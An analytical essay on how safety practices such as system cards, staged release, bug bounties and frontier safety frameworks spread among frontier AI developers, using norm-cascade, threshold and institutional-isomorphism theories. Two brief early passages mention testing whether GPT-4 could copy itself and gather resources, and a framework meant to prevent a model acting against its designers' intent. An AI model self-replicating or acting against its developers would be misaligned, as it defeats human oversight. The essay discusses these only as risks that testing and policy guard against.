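# Norm cascades and the spread of safety practices among frontier AI developers

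## What are the practices, and when does a practice count as a norm?

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Between 2019 and 2026, these companies came to share four safety practices, to differing degrees. They publish a system card with a new model, release some models in stages, pay outsiders who report flaws, and publish a frontier safety framework, which is a policy on what they will do if a model becomes dangerous. No law required any of these practices when the first company adopted it.

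Political scientists call the rapid spread of a new standard of behaviour a norm cascade. After some point, most members of a group adopt the standard mainly because others already have. The four practices may have spread this way. They may also have spread because companies that build the same technology, hire from the same pool of people and answer to the same governments tend to arrive at the same measures. To tell these explanations apart, we need to be fairly careful about what the practices are and what would make any of them a norm.

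### The four practices

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards, so that the developer is not the only one who knows how a widely used model can fail. OpenAI (2023) included one in its technical report on GPT-4, the language model it introduced that March. The *GPT-4 System Card* describes how more than 50 experts probed the model for weaknesses, and compares an early version with few safeguards to the launched version. OpenAI also arranged for the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, to test whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources on its own, and reported that the model probably could not yet do so. The company described its safeguards as limited and in some cases brittle.

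The term "system card" predates its use for reports on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to the GPT-4 card that it drew on earlier model cards (documents that describe a single model) and system cards. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (February 2022) had presented an "inaugural AI System Card" for the software that ranks posts in Instagram's feed. Meta wanted to show users how the software picks what they see, not to report dangerous capabilities, so two companies that both publish system cards may be following different practices.

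Staged release means giving access to a model in steps, by size, user group or capability, while the developer and others study its risks. The standard example is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would withhold the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and release a much smaller one. It released a medium-sized version in May and one with 774 million parameters in August. OpenAI hoped to prevent people from cheaply mass-producing fake news articles, impersonation, spam and phishing. The pauses between releases were meant to give people time to examine each model before a stronger one came out.

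Later releases were staged by user group rather than model size. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022) describes an image generator released to a limited number of trusted users in April 2022, then to as many as 1,000 new users a week. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* describes a more recent video generator, with initial access by limited invitation and restrictions on uploading video and photorealistic images of people.

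A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws in a system, so that the company can fix them before someone exploits them. OpenAI (2023) opened one on 11 April 2023 with the bounty platform Bugcrowd, offering from $200 for minor findings to $20,000 for exceptional ones. The offer covered security flaws in OpenAI's systems but did not reward researchers for getting the model to give dangerous advice. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI teams with Bugcrowd to offer cybersecurity bug bounty program* (2023) quotes the company's view that model safety issues "do not fit well within a bug bounty program".

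A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy that ties dangerous capability levels to required safeguards. Anthropic (2023) published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), on 19 September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely after the biosafety levels that the US government sets for handling dangerous organisms:

- Level 1 covered systems with no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a program that only plays chess.
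- Level 2, where Anthropic placed the models of the day, covered early signs of danger, for instance bioweapon instructions too unreliable to be of use, or no better than what a search engine finds.
- Level 3 began where a model substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or showed a low level of autonomous ability.
- Anthropic left level 4 and above undefined, as too far from existing systems.

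In this first version of the policy, Anthropic committed to pausing training if its models advanced faster than its ability to meet the safety requirements. The policy was meant to prevent large-scale devastation caused by terrorists or states misusing a model, or by a model acting on its own against its designers' intent.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024, since updated) counts twelve companies that had published such a policy by December 2025. The survey is by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR found capability thresholds in only nine of the policies. Those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA had none, so on a strict reading of the definition they were safety policies but not frontier safety frameworks.

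The companies' own pages give these dates for early adoptions:

- Staged release: OpenAI, for GPT-2, from 14 February 2019.
- System card: OpenAI, for GPT-4, in March 2023 (Meta used the name on 23 February 2022).
- Bug bounty: OpenAI, for security flaws, on 11 April 2023.
- Frontier safety framework: Anthropic, with the RSP, on 19 September 2023.

The middle two dates need qualification. OpenAI had published a system card for DALL·E 2, which its *DALL·E 3 System Card* links to, before it published one for GPT-4. The bounty was new for OpenAI, but larger software companies such as Google and Microsoft had paid for reports of security flaws for years.

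### Practice, norm and law

A practice is something companies do, whether or not anyone thinks they ought to. Frontier developers train their models on specialised chips in large data centres, but nobody would reproach a company that found another way. A norm is a shared standard of what members of a group ought to do, so a company that departs from one risks reproach. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. They were writing about states, but the definition isn't limited to them. In their view, the quality of "oughtness" separates norms from other kinds of rules. A law is a rule that a public authority enacts and can enforce, whatever companies think of it.

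Frontier safety frameworks have gone from one company's practice to a possible norm to a legal requirement for some developers. When Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, it was the only company with such a framework. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes the RSP as a set of protocols that the company was adopting unilaterally. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more joined them later. A company that makes this promise publicly accepts, at least on paper, that a developer like itself ought to have a framework, which is some evidence of a norm. California then passed Senate Bill 53, which says that a large frontier developer "shall write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. A new framework from a company covered by the law is now poor evidence of a norm, because the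 company would have to publish one even if nobody else in the industry expected it to.

Counting adopters does not settle whether a norm exists. It would be circular to infer a norm from twelve published policies and then use the norm to explain those policies. Finnemore and Sikkink avoid this by looking for evidence of a norm in people's justifications, separately from the behaviour the norm is supposed to explain. People who depart from a norm tend to give reasons, and those reasons stay on record. For example, the United States explained why it felt compelled to keep using land mines in South Korea, and it would have had no need to explain this without the emerging norm against them.

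The same test works on companies. If a developer releases a model without a system card and explains that the model is only a preview, or too minor to need one, it has conceded that people expected a card, whether or not the excuse is good. If another developer leaves out the card, gives no reason and hears no complaint, there is probably no norm.

By this test, the release of GPT-2 points to the norm OpenAI was departing from, that AI researchers publish their work openly. OpenAI defended its decision to stage the release at length in 2019. It listed the possible misuses, quoted a passage from its charter about publishing less for safety reasons, called the decision an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right. A laboratory that released its whole model that year had far less to explain. This fits Finnemore and Sikkink's view that a new norm always has to compete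 with older ones. By the same test, staged release became a norm, if it ever did, when companies began to justify releasing everything at once.

Justifications are imperfect evidence of a norm. OpenAI's remark about what did not belong in its bug bounty may have been simply a notice to participants about which reports would earn money. A company may also be answering a regulator or a worried customer rather than its peers. Silence is even harder to interpret. Finnemore and Sikkink point out that people who follow a fully internalized norm attract no comment. OpenAI still publishes system cards for products well outside its main language models, such as the image generator in *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026). If nobody remarks on a card like that, perhaps everyone takes it for granted, or perhaps nobody reads it. Departures from a norm are more informative than compliance, but there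 are fewer of them to study when the norm is strong.

### Did rivals copy, or respond to the same causes?

The central question is whether early adopters set norms that their competitors copied. The competitors may have copied them, responded to the same causes as the early adopters, or done both.

Copying, or imitation, here means adopting a practice that a company would not have adopted, or not at that time or in that form, if another company had not done so first. Companies occasionally more or less say that they copied, but in most cases the evidence is less direct. In 2019 the start-up AI21 Labs released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator, and described it as equal in size to the public versions of GPT-2 and of Grover, a similar model from academic researchers. The company evidently based its limit on what others had done.

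In a convergent response, several companies adopt similar practices because each faced the same risk, law or deadline, or drew on the same source of ideas. For example, Anthropic credited ARC Evals, the group that became METR, with originating the approach behind the RSP. If a second company also took the idea from ARC Evals, the two frameworks would be similar even though neither company copied the other. People also carry ideas between companies. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark helped write OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement, and all three later co-founded Anthropic. This kind of spread doesn't fit well as either copying a rival or responding separately.

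The third answer is more than a compromise, because the definition of imitation separates whether a company adopts a practice, when it does so, and in what form. A company might publish a framework because it had promised to at Seoul, choose the month because a deadline was near, and include capability thresholds because Anthropic's policy had them. In that case, only the form would be imitation. The two most useful bodies of theory here also allow for mixed causes. Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of a norm into emergence, cascade and internalization, with different motives at each stage. Sociologists who study why organisations grow alike distinguish between the pressure of power and law, copying under uncertainty, and the influence of shared professions.

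Early adopters' intentions do not settle whether a practice is a norm. Anthropic hoped that its policy would create a "race to the top" if it became an industry standard, and said it published the policy partly because it wanted all frontier developers to adopt similar ones. In the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI encouraged other developers to take several steps, including layered safeguards and safety tests that cover emergent risks, though the list did not include publishing system cards. Both companies were acting as norm entrepreneurs, people or organisations that try to persuade others to accept a new norm. But Finnemore and Sikkink stress that many emerging norms never reach the tipping point, so an attempt to establish a norm is little evidence that it succeeded.

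The answer matters most for judging work that made a practice available early, such as the research at ARC Evals or the months someone inside a company spends writing the first document of its kind. The value of such work depends on what would have happened without it. Twelve companies have published policies. If each of the other eleven adopted one a year sooner because Anthropic had gone first, going first added eleven company-years of coverage, plus any effect at Anthropic itself. If the eleven would have published in the same month regardless, it added none. The real figure could be between these or outside them, and a funder or researcher who assumes either one will badly misjudge the next similar project.

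Influence is also not always to a developer's credit, because a company that copies an early version of a practice may copy its gaps too. For example, a rival that modeled its bug bounty on OpenAI's 2023 program would have excluded model safety issues, as OpenAI did.

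## How does a norm spread from a few adopters to nearly all?

Political scientists often explain the spread of norms with the life cycle of emergence, cascade and internalization that Finnemore and Sikkink proposed in 1998. The two drew it from research on states and illustrated it mainly with women's rights and the laws of war. The people, motives and methods differ between stages, so the first adopters' reasons may do little to explain why later ones adopt the norm.

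### Emergence and the tipping point

A norm begins with norm entrepreneurs, who try to persuade others to accept it, such as Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker whose experience at the battle of Solferino in 1859 led him to help found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross. The organisation promoted the first Geneva Convention, under which armies treat medical staff and wounded soldiers as neutral. Finnemore and Sikkink find it very difficult to explain the motives of people like Dunant without referring to empathy, altruism or belief in the idea itself.

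Persuading people often means changing what they think their interests are. Commanders at the time regarded captured doctors and supplies as spoils of war, and Dunant and his colleagues had to convince them that protecting the wounded was compatible with their war aims. Persuasion also depends on wording. Opponents of "female circumcision" won little support when they used that name, because many people approve of male circumcision. They gained support once they called the practice mutilation and campaigned against it as violence against women.

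Norm entrepreneurs also need an organisation to work from, which Finnemore and Sikkink call a platform. They may build one, as Dunant did, or use an existing organisation that has other purposes. An existing organisation tends to shape the norms it promotes. At the World Bank, many economists resisted norms about poverty and basic needs because they could not quantify the costs and benefits. A safety team inside an AI company is probably in a similar position. It has money and an audience, but its employer is unlikely to promote a norm that would ruin the business.

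When enough states have accepted the norm, it reaches a tipping point and spreads much faster. Women's suffrage reached its first twenty states by 1930, more than eighty years after the 1848 Seneca Falls meeting on women's rights. About 48 more states adopted it in the next twenty years. The reasons for adoption also changed, which is better evidence of a tipping point than speed alone. No country adopted women's suffrage before 1930 without strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home, but after that countries adopted it without such pressure, and influence from abroad mattered far more.

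The ban on anti-personnel land mines spread faster. By May 1997, 60 states supported it, and Finnemore and Sikkink count 124 behind the treaty that December. In both cases, adoption sped up once about a third of the world's states had accepted the norm. Finnemore and Sikkink tentatively suggest that norms rarely tip before that point, which makes one third closer to a minimum than to a trigger. They also note that scholars had not yet explained why norms tip or how to predict when one will.

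It also matters which states adopt. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm cannot achieve its aim without that state. France and Britain were critical to the land mine ban because they produced mines, unlike countries that neither made nor used them. Their decision to support the treaty in mid-1997 may have helped set off the cascade. A state can also be critical because of its moral standing, as South Africa was under Nelson Mandela. A cascade needs some critical states but not all of them. The land mine norm cascaded even though the United States refused to support the treaty.

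### Cascade and internalization

After the tipping point, a norm spreads mainly through socialization, which is pressure on the remaining states to behave as members of the group do. Governments praise states that conform, censure those that don't, and sometimes add sanctions or incentives. Campaigners and international organisations also take part. After the first Geneva Convention, the Red Cross helped states teach the new rules to their soldiers, and collected and publicised information about violations. Finnemore and Sikkink avoid the word "contagion" for this stage because it makes the process sound too passive.

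Governments give in to this pressure partly to protect their legitimacy. A government with a reputation as a rogue loses trust abroad, and its own citizens may think less of it when they compare it with others. Governments also want to show that they belong, and leaders want to think well of themselves. Campaigners use this by pointing out where a leader's actions contradict his words. Once enough states have accepted a norm, people expect any state, or at least any liberal one, to follow it, so holding out harms a state in a way it didn't before.

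In the last stage, people follow the norm out of habit and stop debating it. Few people today debate whether women should vote or whether armies should spare medics. Much of this acceptance comes from professional training, which teaches people what to value as well as how to do a job. Doctors learn to put life above all else, and when members of a profession staff a government agency, they bring their values with them. Repetition also builds the habit. An engineer who has drafted a system card for every model she has worked on may draft the next one without asking whether the company should publish it.

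### Thresholds among twelve companies

The life cycle describes tipping without explaining it. Twenty years earlier, the sociologist Mark Granovetter had worked out a possible mechanism in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He gave each member of a group a threshold, the number or proportion of others who must act before that member will. At the threshold, the benefits of joining in begin to outweigh the drawbacks. His main example was a riot, which becomes safer to join as it grows, but he meant the model to cover any choice between two options that depends on how many others have chosen each.

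Suppose twelve companies, A to L, are deciding whether to publish a frontier safety framework. Each has a threshold, which is the number of other companies that must publish before it will. A's threshold is 0, so it will publish regardless of what the others do. B's is 1, C's is 2, and so on up to L's, which is 11. Once A publishes, B does too. Two adopters are enough for C, and the process continues until all twelve have published.

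If B's threshold is 2 instead of 1, A still publishes, but B and C both wait for a second adopter and no other company is willing to be the second. Adoption stops at one company. Eleven of the twelve companies are the same as before, but an observer would probably describe the first industry as committed to safety and the second as indifferent, except for A. The table adds two more cases.

| Thresholds of the twelve companies | Average threshold | Companies that adopt |
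|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 … 11 | 5.5 | 12 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3 … 11 | about 5.6 | 1 |
| all 1 | 1 | 0 |
| all 0 | 0 | 12 |

Let F(n) be the number of companies with a threshold of n or less. If n companies have adopted by one date, F(n) will have adopted by the next, and adoption stops when F(n) = n. In the second case, adoption stops at one company because only A has a threshold of 1 or less, so F(1) = 1. In general, all N members of a group adopt only if F(n) is greater than n for every n from 0 to N − 1 (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020, *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*).

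In the third case, every company would publish as soon as one other did, but none will go first. These companies are far more willing on average than those in the first case, so adoption may reveal little about willingness. Adoption can also stall when a group splits into two camps. In a ten-agent example in *Institutional Harm through Threshold Cascades* (2026), everyone adopts when the thresholds are evenly spaced, but when they cluster at low and high values, adoption cannot spread from the low cluster to the high one.

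An outside push can close a gap. If a government persuaded B to publish in the second case, there would be two adopters, so C would follow, and then the other nine. Those ten adoptions, from C to L, would depend on both A's example and the government's push, so it would be wrong to credit either one alone.

Participation can jump suddenly even when thresholds are not evenly spaced. Granovetter also modeled 100 people whose thresholds followed a bell curve around an average of 25, and changed the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the thresholds varied. Roughly six people joined the riot when the standard deviation was just below about 12.2, and nearly all 100 joined when it was just above that value.

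Chance also matters. Granovetter imagined crowds of 100 forming at random in a city where every threshold from 0% to 99% was equally common. He calculated that about half would produce at most one rioter, because they happened to lack someone with a threshold of 0% or 1%. The same calculation for groups of twelve, with thresholds from 0 to 11 equally common, gives 49%.

Larger groups can partly escape this problem. Macy and Evtushenko let people occasionally act against their thresholds, and in groups of 1,000 everyone soon joined in, because someone always happened to fill any gap in the thresholds. In groups of ten, the outcome remained very hard to predict. The share who joined had a standard deviation of 21 percentage points from group to group, compared with 27 when nobody acted against their threshold. A group of twelve companies is much closer in size to ten than to 1,000, so the same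 industry could plausibly have ended up with one framework or twelve.

People can reach their threshold for joining in without believing that the behaviour is right. Granovetter cites interviews with delinquent boys, most of whom neither thought it right to break the law nor particularly wanted to, but joined in because a boy who refused lost status. Companies could likewise all publish frameworks without any of them believing that a developer ought to have one. The model can therefore explain how a practice cascades, but it can't show that a norm spread with it.

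In the table's fourth case, convergent response, every company has a threshold of 0, so each would have published even if no other company had. Granovetter borrows an example from the sociologist Max Weber, in which people on a street open their umbrellas when a shower starts because it is raining, not because others are doing so. He considers the threshold model in effect falsified if most thresholds are either 0 or so high that nothing will move the company.

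We cannot tell which case we are in from the order in which companies adopted. We could give the first company a threshold of 0, the second a threshold of 1, and so on, and any list of dates would look like a perfect cascade. Granovetter calls this procedure tautological. A real test requires estimating thresholds before the event. Granovetter reports one such test on family planning in Korean villages, in which David Dozier estimated thresholds from women's circumstances in 18 villages and predicted adoption in five others. The predictions were good when the estimates explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, although some of the circumstances may have been measured too late to count as causes. Nobody can repeat this test on frontier developers, because there is only one such industry.

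### From states to companies

Diplomats largely agree on the list of some 190 states, but there is no settled list of frontier developers, which number about a dozen. The earliest tipping point under the one-third rule therefore depends on which companies are counted. It would be two of the five best-known developers, four of twelve, or seven of the twenty companies that eventually joined the Seoul commitments. A norm could have passed the threshold on one list and be well short of it on another.

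The idea of a critical actor applies more easily to companies. A frontier safety framework is meant to prevent catastrophes, so the critical companies are those that could build a model capable of causing one. If eleven of twelve developers adopted the norm but the twelfth had the most capable model and few safeguards, the norm would largely fail in its purpose. A developer far behind the frontier is more like a country that has no land mines, because its adoption raises the number of adopters but does little to improve safety.

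The model explains late adoption mostly by legitimacy and esteem. Companies also need to make money, but legitimacy can help them do so. Finnemore and Sikkink point out that following a norm can often be in an actor's interest, and a company that loses legitimacy can lose customers, staff and the goodwill of regulators. In a footnote, they also mention activists putting pressure on a company directly, in the campaign against McDonald's over its clamshell sandwich containers.

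The profit motive hinders adoption more when a practice is costly. If a safety practice delays releases, each rival that adopts it may leave more customers for the companies that don't. A company may also adopt a practice to stand out and lose interest once everyone has it. Granovetter excludes this behaviour from his basic model by assuming that people who join as a group grows will not want to leave as it grows further. He compares the exception to a diner who avoids both an empty restaurant and one with a very long wait. If enough actors behave this way, adoption may never stabilise.

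In the norm life cycle, norm entrepreneurs usually persuade states from outside. Orchard and Wiener (2023), in *Norms and Norm Contestation*, object that this overlooks states that act as entrepreneurs themselves. The objection is at least as strong for AI companies, since Anthropic published the first framework and urged its competitors to adopt similar ones. Rivals may suspect a company in this position of promoting a standard it already meets in order to slow them down, a difficulty the Red Cross didn't have.

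The suffrage evidence suggests how to look for a tipping point among companies. If there was one, the early adopters should be companies whose founders or staff pressed for the practice, and the later ones should include companies where nobody inside had asked for it. But with four early adopters and eight late ones, a mistake about one or two companies could change the result.

### Objections and replies

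Critics can fairly call the idea of a tipping point circular, because we judge whether a norm has tipped by whether it goes on to spread. Finnemore and Sikkink's test of justifications partly answers this objection. For treaties, they also suggest using the number of ratifications required for the treaty to take effect as a marker, since negotiators set it in advance. These replies support the general idea of a cascade better than they support the one-third rule. Finnemore and Sikkink give two examples of that rule, both of norms that succeeded.

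Bloomfield (2015) argues in *Norm antipreneurs and theorising resistance to normative change* that early research had a wider bias, in that researchers mostly studied norms that spread, often liberal ones, and came to treat progress as the normal course of events. Finnemore and Sikkink do discuss the temperance campaign against alcohol, which failed even though many of the same people had organised the campaigns for women's suffrage and against slavery. But temperance stalled before its tipping point, so it doesn't show how often norms stall after a third of states have accepted them. To find out, researchers would need a list of all the norms that got that far, including those that then failed.

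Bloomfield also thinks that the life cycle neglects the people who resist. He calls people who defend an established norm against challengers norm antipreneurs. They can deny that there is a problem and, if that fails, attack the proposed solution, which is untested. People also tend to prefer what they already have. Existing rules may help antipreneurs too. For example, the International Whaling Commission can change its catch quotas only with three quarters of the votes. Opponents of whaling recruited new members, raising the total from 17 in 1979 to 39 in 1982, and won a ban on commercial whaling. The same rule then protected the ban. Bloomfield estimates that Japan and its allies would need about 45 more members on their side to overturn it.

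AI companies have no such commission, so a reluctant developer cannot veto a new practice for the whole industry. But it can use the other two defences, first calling catastrophic risks speculative and then calling capability thresholds unworkable. It can also appeal to an older norm, as supporters of open publication could when OpenAI held back GPT-2. Bloomfield argues that a norm's failure to spread needs explaining as much as its success does, though he does not claim that antipreneurs always win. A history that begins with the companies that adopted a practice will tend to miss the ones that blocked or delayed it.

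People who accept a norm may understand it differently without realising it. Orchard and Wiener criticise the life cycle for assuming that a norm's meaning stays fixed once states have accepted it. In 2008 the government of Myanmar restricted foreign aid after a cyclone, and the French foreign minister suggested that the UN authorise aid without the government's consent under the "responsibility to protect", a principle about protecting people from atrocities. Most governments rejected this reading, but it matched how France had long understood the protection of civilians. Developers can likewise disagree about what a frontier safety framework is, as the three published policies without capability thresholds suggest.

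Disagreement of this kind may help a norm. Bloomfield discusses work by Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann, who argue that disputes over how to apply a norm usually strengthen it, because people learn what it requires, while disputes over whether it is right weaken it. He argues that this distinction is too neat for new norms, which need precedents to become established. When a developer excuses a missing system card by calling its model a preview, its peers can make the norm clearer by agreeing on when a preview needs a card, but if they let the excuse pass, the next developer can cite it.

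## Why do competing organisations come to resemble one another?

Sociologists who study organisations have a broader explanation than the norm life cycle for why members of a group grow alike, one that also covers cases in which nobody thinks the shared behaviour is right. The best-known version is *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983, reprinted in 2000), in which Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why organisations in the same field are so similar. They called the process of becoming alike isomorphism, and observed that managers who try to change their organisations for good reasons often end up making them more like the others.

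One cause is ordinary competition. If one way of working is cheaper or better, the companies that use it outsell the rest, which either adopt it or go out of business. DiMaggio and Powell call this competitive isomorphism and think it matters most where many firms compete in an open market. Competition probably explains why frontier developers all train large neural networks on specialised chips. It explains less well why they publish system cards, which are reports on a model's risks, because publishing one doesn't change how well the model works, although some corporate buyers may want to see one.

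Organisations also need governments, investors, staff and the public to regard them as legitimate. DiMaggio and Powell call it institutional isomorphism when organisations grow alike for this reason. *Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity* (Harrison, 2024) describes a small-scale example that Powell saw at Yale in 1979. Students who came to campus in jeans and bright colours changed into white shirts and navy jackets in the bathrooms before interviews with consulting firms. The jackets didn't make them better consultants, but the students believed nobody would take them seriously without one.

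### Coercion, mimicry and shared professions

DiMaggio and Powell divide institutional isomorphism into coercive, mimetic and normative processes.

Coercive isomorphism occurs when an organisation gives in to pressure from a government, funder or customer it depends on, whether that pressure is a formal rule or an expectation. DiMaggio and Powell predict that organisations will grow more alike the more they depend on the same source of support. A law such as California's Senate Bill 53 is the clearest example for AI developers, but a large cloud company that refused to host any model without a system card would have much the same effect.

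Mimetic isomorphism occurs when managers who can't tell which methods work, or whose goals are vague, copy an organisation that seems successful or legitimate. The theory predicts that organisations will copy more when the link between means and ends is unclear, and that a field will converge faster when it has few visible organisational models to copy. AI21 Labs was probably copying in this way when it matched the size of the publicly released GPT-2.

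Normative isomorphism comes from professions. People who took the same degrees and belong to the same associations tend to agree on how to do their work, and they bring these views to whichever organisation employs them. DiMaggio and Powell therefore expect more similarity where employers hire on academic credentials and managers are active in professional associations. For example, a security engineer who has run bug bounties at a software company may regard them as routine when she joins an AI developer.

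"Normative" has a narrower meaning here than "norm" does elsewhere. A norm in Finnemore and Sikkink's sense can spread through any of the three processes, including coercion.

Staff who change employers are an important channel for spreading professional norms, and AI developers often hire from each other. Harrison notes that organisations' structures grow more alike as a field professionalises and its employees switch companies. A researcher who wrote risk reports at one developer already knows what such a report contains, whom to ask for the test results and how long the work takes. If her new employer asks her for one, it will probably resemble her earlier reports, even if nobody else at the new company has read them.

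When an employee brings a safety practice to a new company, whether the company is imitating her former employer depends on where she learned the practice. If her former employer invented it, the new company is imitating that employer, though its managers may not know it. If she learned it at university, alongside colleagues who took it to other developers, the companies have converged through shared training. Their finished reports could look identical in either case.

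The three processes often act together. In the early 1980s DiMaggio and Powell watched consultants reorganise WNET, a public television station in New York, after the Reagan administration had cut its funding. The station was under coercive pressure not to upset its critics in Washington. Its future was also uncertain, which encourages copying, and its industry was becoming more professional. The consultants recommended replacing the station's many small, independent departments with a more top-down structure, and WNET came to resemble other broadcasters. Nobody could have told from the new structure which of these pressures had produced it.

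The mechanisms DiMaggio and Powell describe can also make organisations less alike. Beckert (2010) argues that research in this tradition has neglected such divergence and concentrated on similarity. Coercion makes companies alike only if they answer to the same authority, so a Chinese developer and an American one could become less similar by each obeying its own government. Professions can have this effect too. A company that hires mainly security engineers may come to see safety as finding flaws, while one that hires mainly academic researchers may see it as measuring what models can do.

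### Why researchers find so much copying

*The Social Construction of Organizational Knowledge* (Mizruchi and Fein, 1999) examined how researchers had used these ideas in 160 articles from six journals, and looked closely at the 26 that had tried to test the theory with data. Researchers had used mimetic isomorphism far more than the other two processes. Many of their measures of it were ambiguous, because what they took as evidence of copying could equally have been evidence of coercion or professional influence.

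Suppose a researcher counts how many developers have published a frontier safety framework each year, and finds that the remaining companies become more likely to publish one as the count rises. Copying would produce this pattern, but so would growing government pressure on all the companies, or experienced staff spreading through the industry. Statistical tests for contagion also have to tell these explanations apart.

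Copying may also attract more attention because it leaves more evidence. Anyone can compare two published documents and their dates. Officials usually make threats in private, and a company has little reason to announce that it adopted a policy because a large customer insisted.

A sequence of dates or similar documents are therefore weak evidence that AI companies copied each other. Evidence that coercive and professional pressure were too weak to explain the adoption would make a claim of copying much stronger.

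### Copying for legitimacy and copying for information

A company may copy a rival because it thinks the rival knows something. A small developer that sees OpenAI open a bug bounty might infer that OpenAI's security team found the expense worthwhile. It might also open its own bounty to avoid looking careless. DiMaggio and Powell's concept of mimetic isomorphism covers both motives, since it holds that organisations copy those that seem successful or legitimate.

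A company that copies for information would adopt a practice even if nobody outside would ever know, whereas a company that copies for legitimacy gains little from a practice it keeps secret. Neill draws a similar distinction between informational and reputational cascades. The informational model fits best where one choice is objectively correct, as in laboratory experiments where people take turns guessing which urn a ball came from.

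Sensible people who copy one another for information can all make the same mistake. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) explain how in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. In their model, an informational cascade begins when someone who has seen what others did is better off following them, whatever her own information suggests.

Suppose companies decide one after another whether to adopt a safety practice. The practice either works or doesn't, with equal probability, and it is worth adopting if the chance that it works is more than one half. Each company has private evidence, such as an internal trial, that gives the right answer 70% of the time. Each company can see what earlier companies decided but not their evidence.

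Say that the practice does work. The first company has only its own evidence, so it adopts with probability 0.7. The second can infer the first company's evidence from its decision. If its own evidence agrees, it makes the same choice. If not, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and it tosses a coin. There are three possible results:

| First two decisions | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
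| Both adopt: a correct cascade begins | (0.7 × 0.7) + ½(0.7 × 0.3) | 0.595 |
| Both reject: a wrong cascade begins | (0.3 × 0.3) + ½(0.3 × 0.7) | 0.195 |
| One adopts and one rejects: no cascade | ½(0.7 × 0.3) + ½(0.3 × 0.7) | 0.21 |

If the first two companies have adopted the practice, the third adopts it even when its own trial went badly. The first company adopted because its trial went well, and the second probably did too, although it may have tossed a coin. Together, the two adoptions slightly outweigh one bad trial, so the third company still puts the chance that the practice works at about 57%. The fourth company knows that the third would have adopted whatever its trial showed, so it learns nothing from that decision and faces the same calculation, as does every later company. If the first two companies reject the practice, all the others reject it by the same reasoning.

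If the first two companies disagree, their decisions cancel out and the third is in the same position as the first. The chance that no cascade has started is therefore 0.21 after two companies, about 0.04 after four and less than one in 10,000 after twelve. About 25% of cascades are wrong (0.195 ÷ (0.195 + 0.595)).

A company that relied only on its own trial would be wrong 30% of the time, so watching all its rivals barely helps. If twelve companies instead shared their results and followed the majority, they would be wrong only about 8% of the time. In a cascade, nearly all of this evidence stays hidden because companies stop acting on their own results. The figures are the same for a practice that doesn't work, except that the wrong cascade then ends with every company adopting it.

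These cascades are also fragile. Suppose ten companies in a row have adopted a practice, and then someone publishes a negative result that is only as reliable as one company's internal trial. That is enough to make the eleventh company rely on its own evidence again. Bikhchandani and colleagues contrast this with conformity based on sanctions or a wish to fit in, which grows more robust the longer it lasts. If developers kept a practice after good evidence came out that it did nothing, they were probably not copying one another for information.

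In this example, wrong cascades become rarer as the evidence becomes more accurate. If each company's evidence is right 80% of the time, about 14% of cascades are wrong. Pastine and Pastine used simulations to show that more accurate evidence doesn't always make wrong cascades rarer, so better testing inside each company might not prevent a mistaken consensus.

Unlike the companies in the model, real developers can choose when to decide, and a practice that suits one may not suit another. If they consulted the same outside group, as they might have with ARC Evals, their evidence isn't independent and their agreement is less informative than it looks. However, they also publish some of their reasons and test results. Bikhchandani and colleagues find that when people can see each other's evidence, a long enough run of contrary evidence changes everyone's behaviour. A developer therefore helps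 its rivals more by publishing the results that persuaded it to adopt a practice than by only announcing the decision.

### Adopting a practice on paper

Companies that copy a practice for legitimacy need to be seen to have it, which doesn't always require carrying it out. Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) described this gap before DiMaggio and Powell wrote their paper. It distinguishes an organisation's formal structure (its departments, policies and programmes) from its daily work. Organisations often adopt a structure because society regards it as proper, and they gain support for doing so whether or not it improves the work. One of the paper's examples is the No Smoking sign, which protects a company from charges of negligence even if nobody enforces it.

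The structure then interferes with the work. General rules fit particular cases badly, and rules that come from different parts of society can contradict each other. An organisation could refuse to adopt the rules, admit that it doesn't follow them or promise to reform, but any of these would reduce the legitimacy it was seeking. Meyer and Rowan argue that it usually keeps the structure and loosens the connection between the structure and the work, which they call decoupling. Managers leave the details to professionals, set vague goals (hospitals aim to treat patients rather than cure them) and avoid collecting data that might show failure.

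A frontier developer could do the same with a safety framework. It could promise "appropriate" safeguards without defining them, or publish the number of tests it ran rather than an estimate of the remaining risk. Meyer and Rowan expect organisations to rely more on approved procedures when outsiders can't easily judge the results, so this could easily happen with safety. A customer can tell within minutes whether a model writes good code but can't check whether it is slightly more likely than its rivals to help someone make a weapon.

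Meyer and Rowan observe that outsiders such as trustees, accreditors and government agencies often go along with decoupling by avoiding close inspection and accepting credentials at face value. Inspection implies that people may not be acting competently or in good faith, and it can reveal failures that embarrass everyone involved. An outside reviewer who confirms that a developer has a framework may therefore not know whether anyone follows it.

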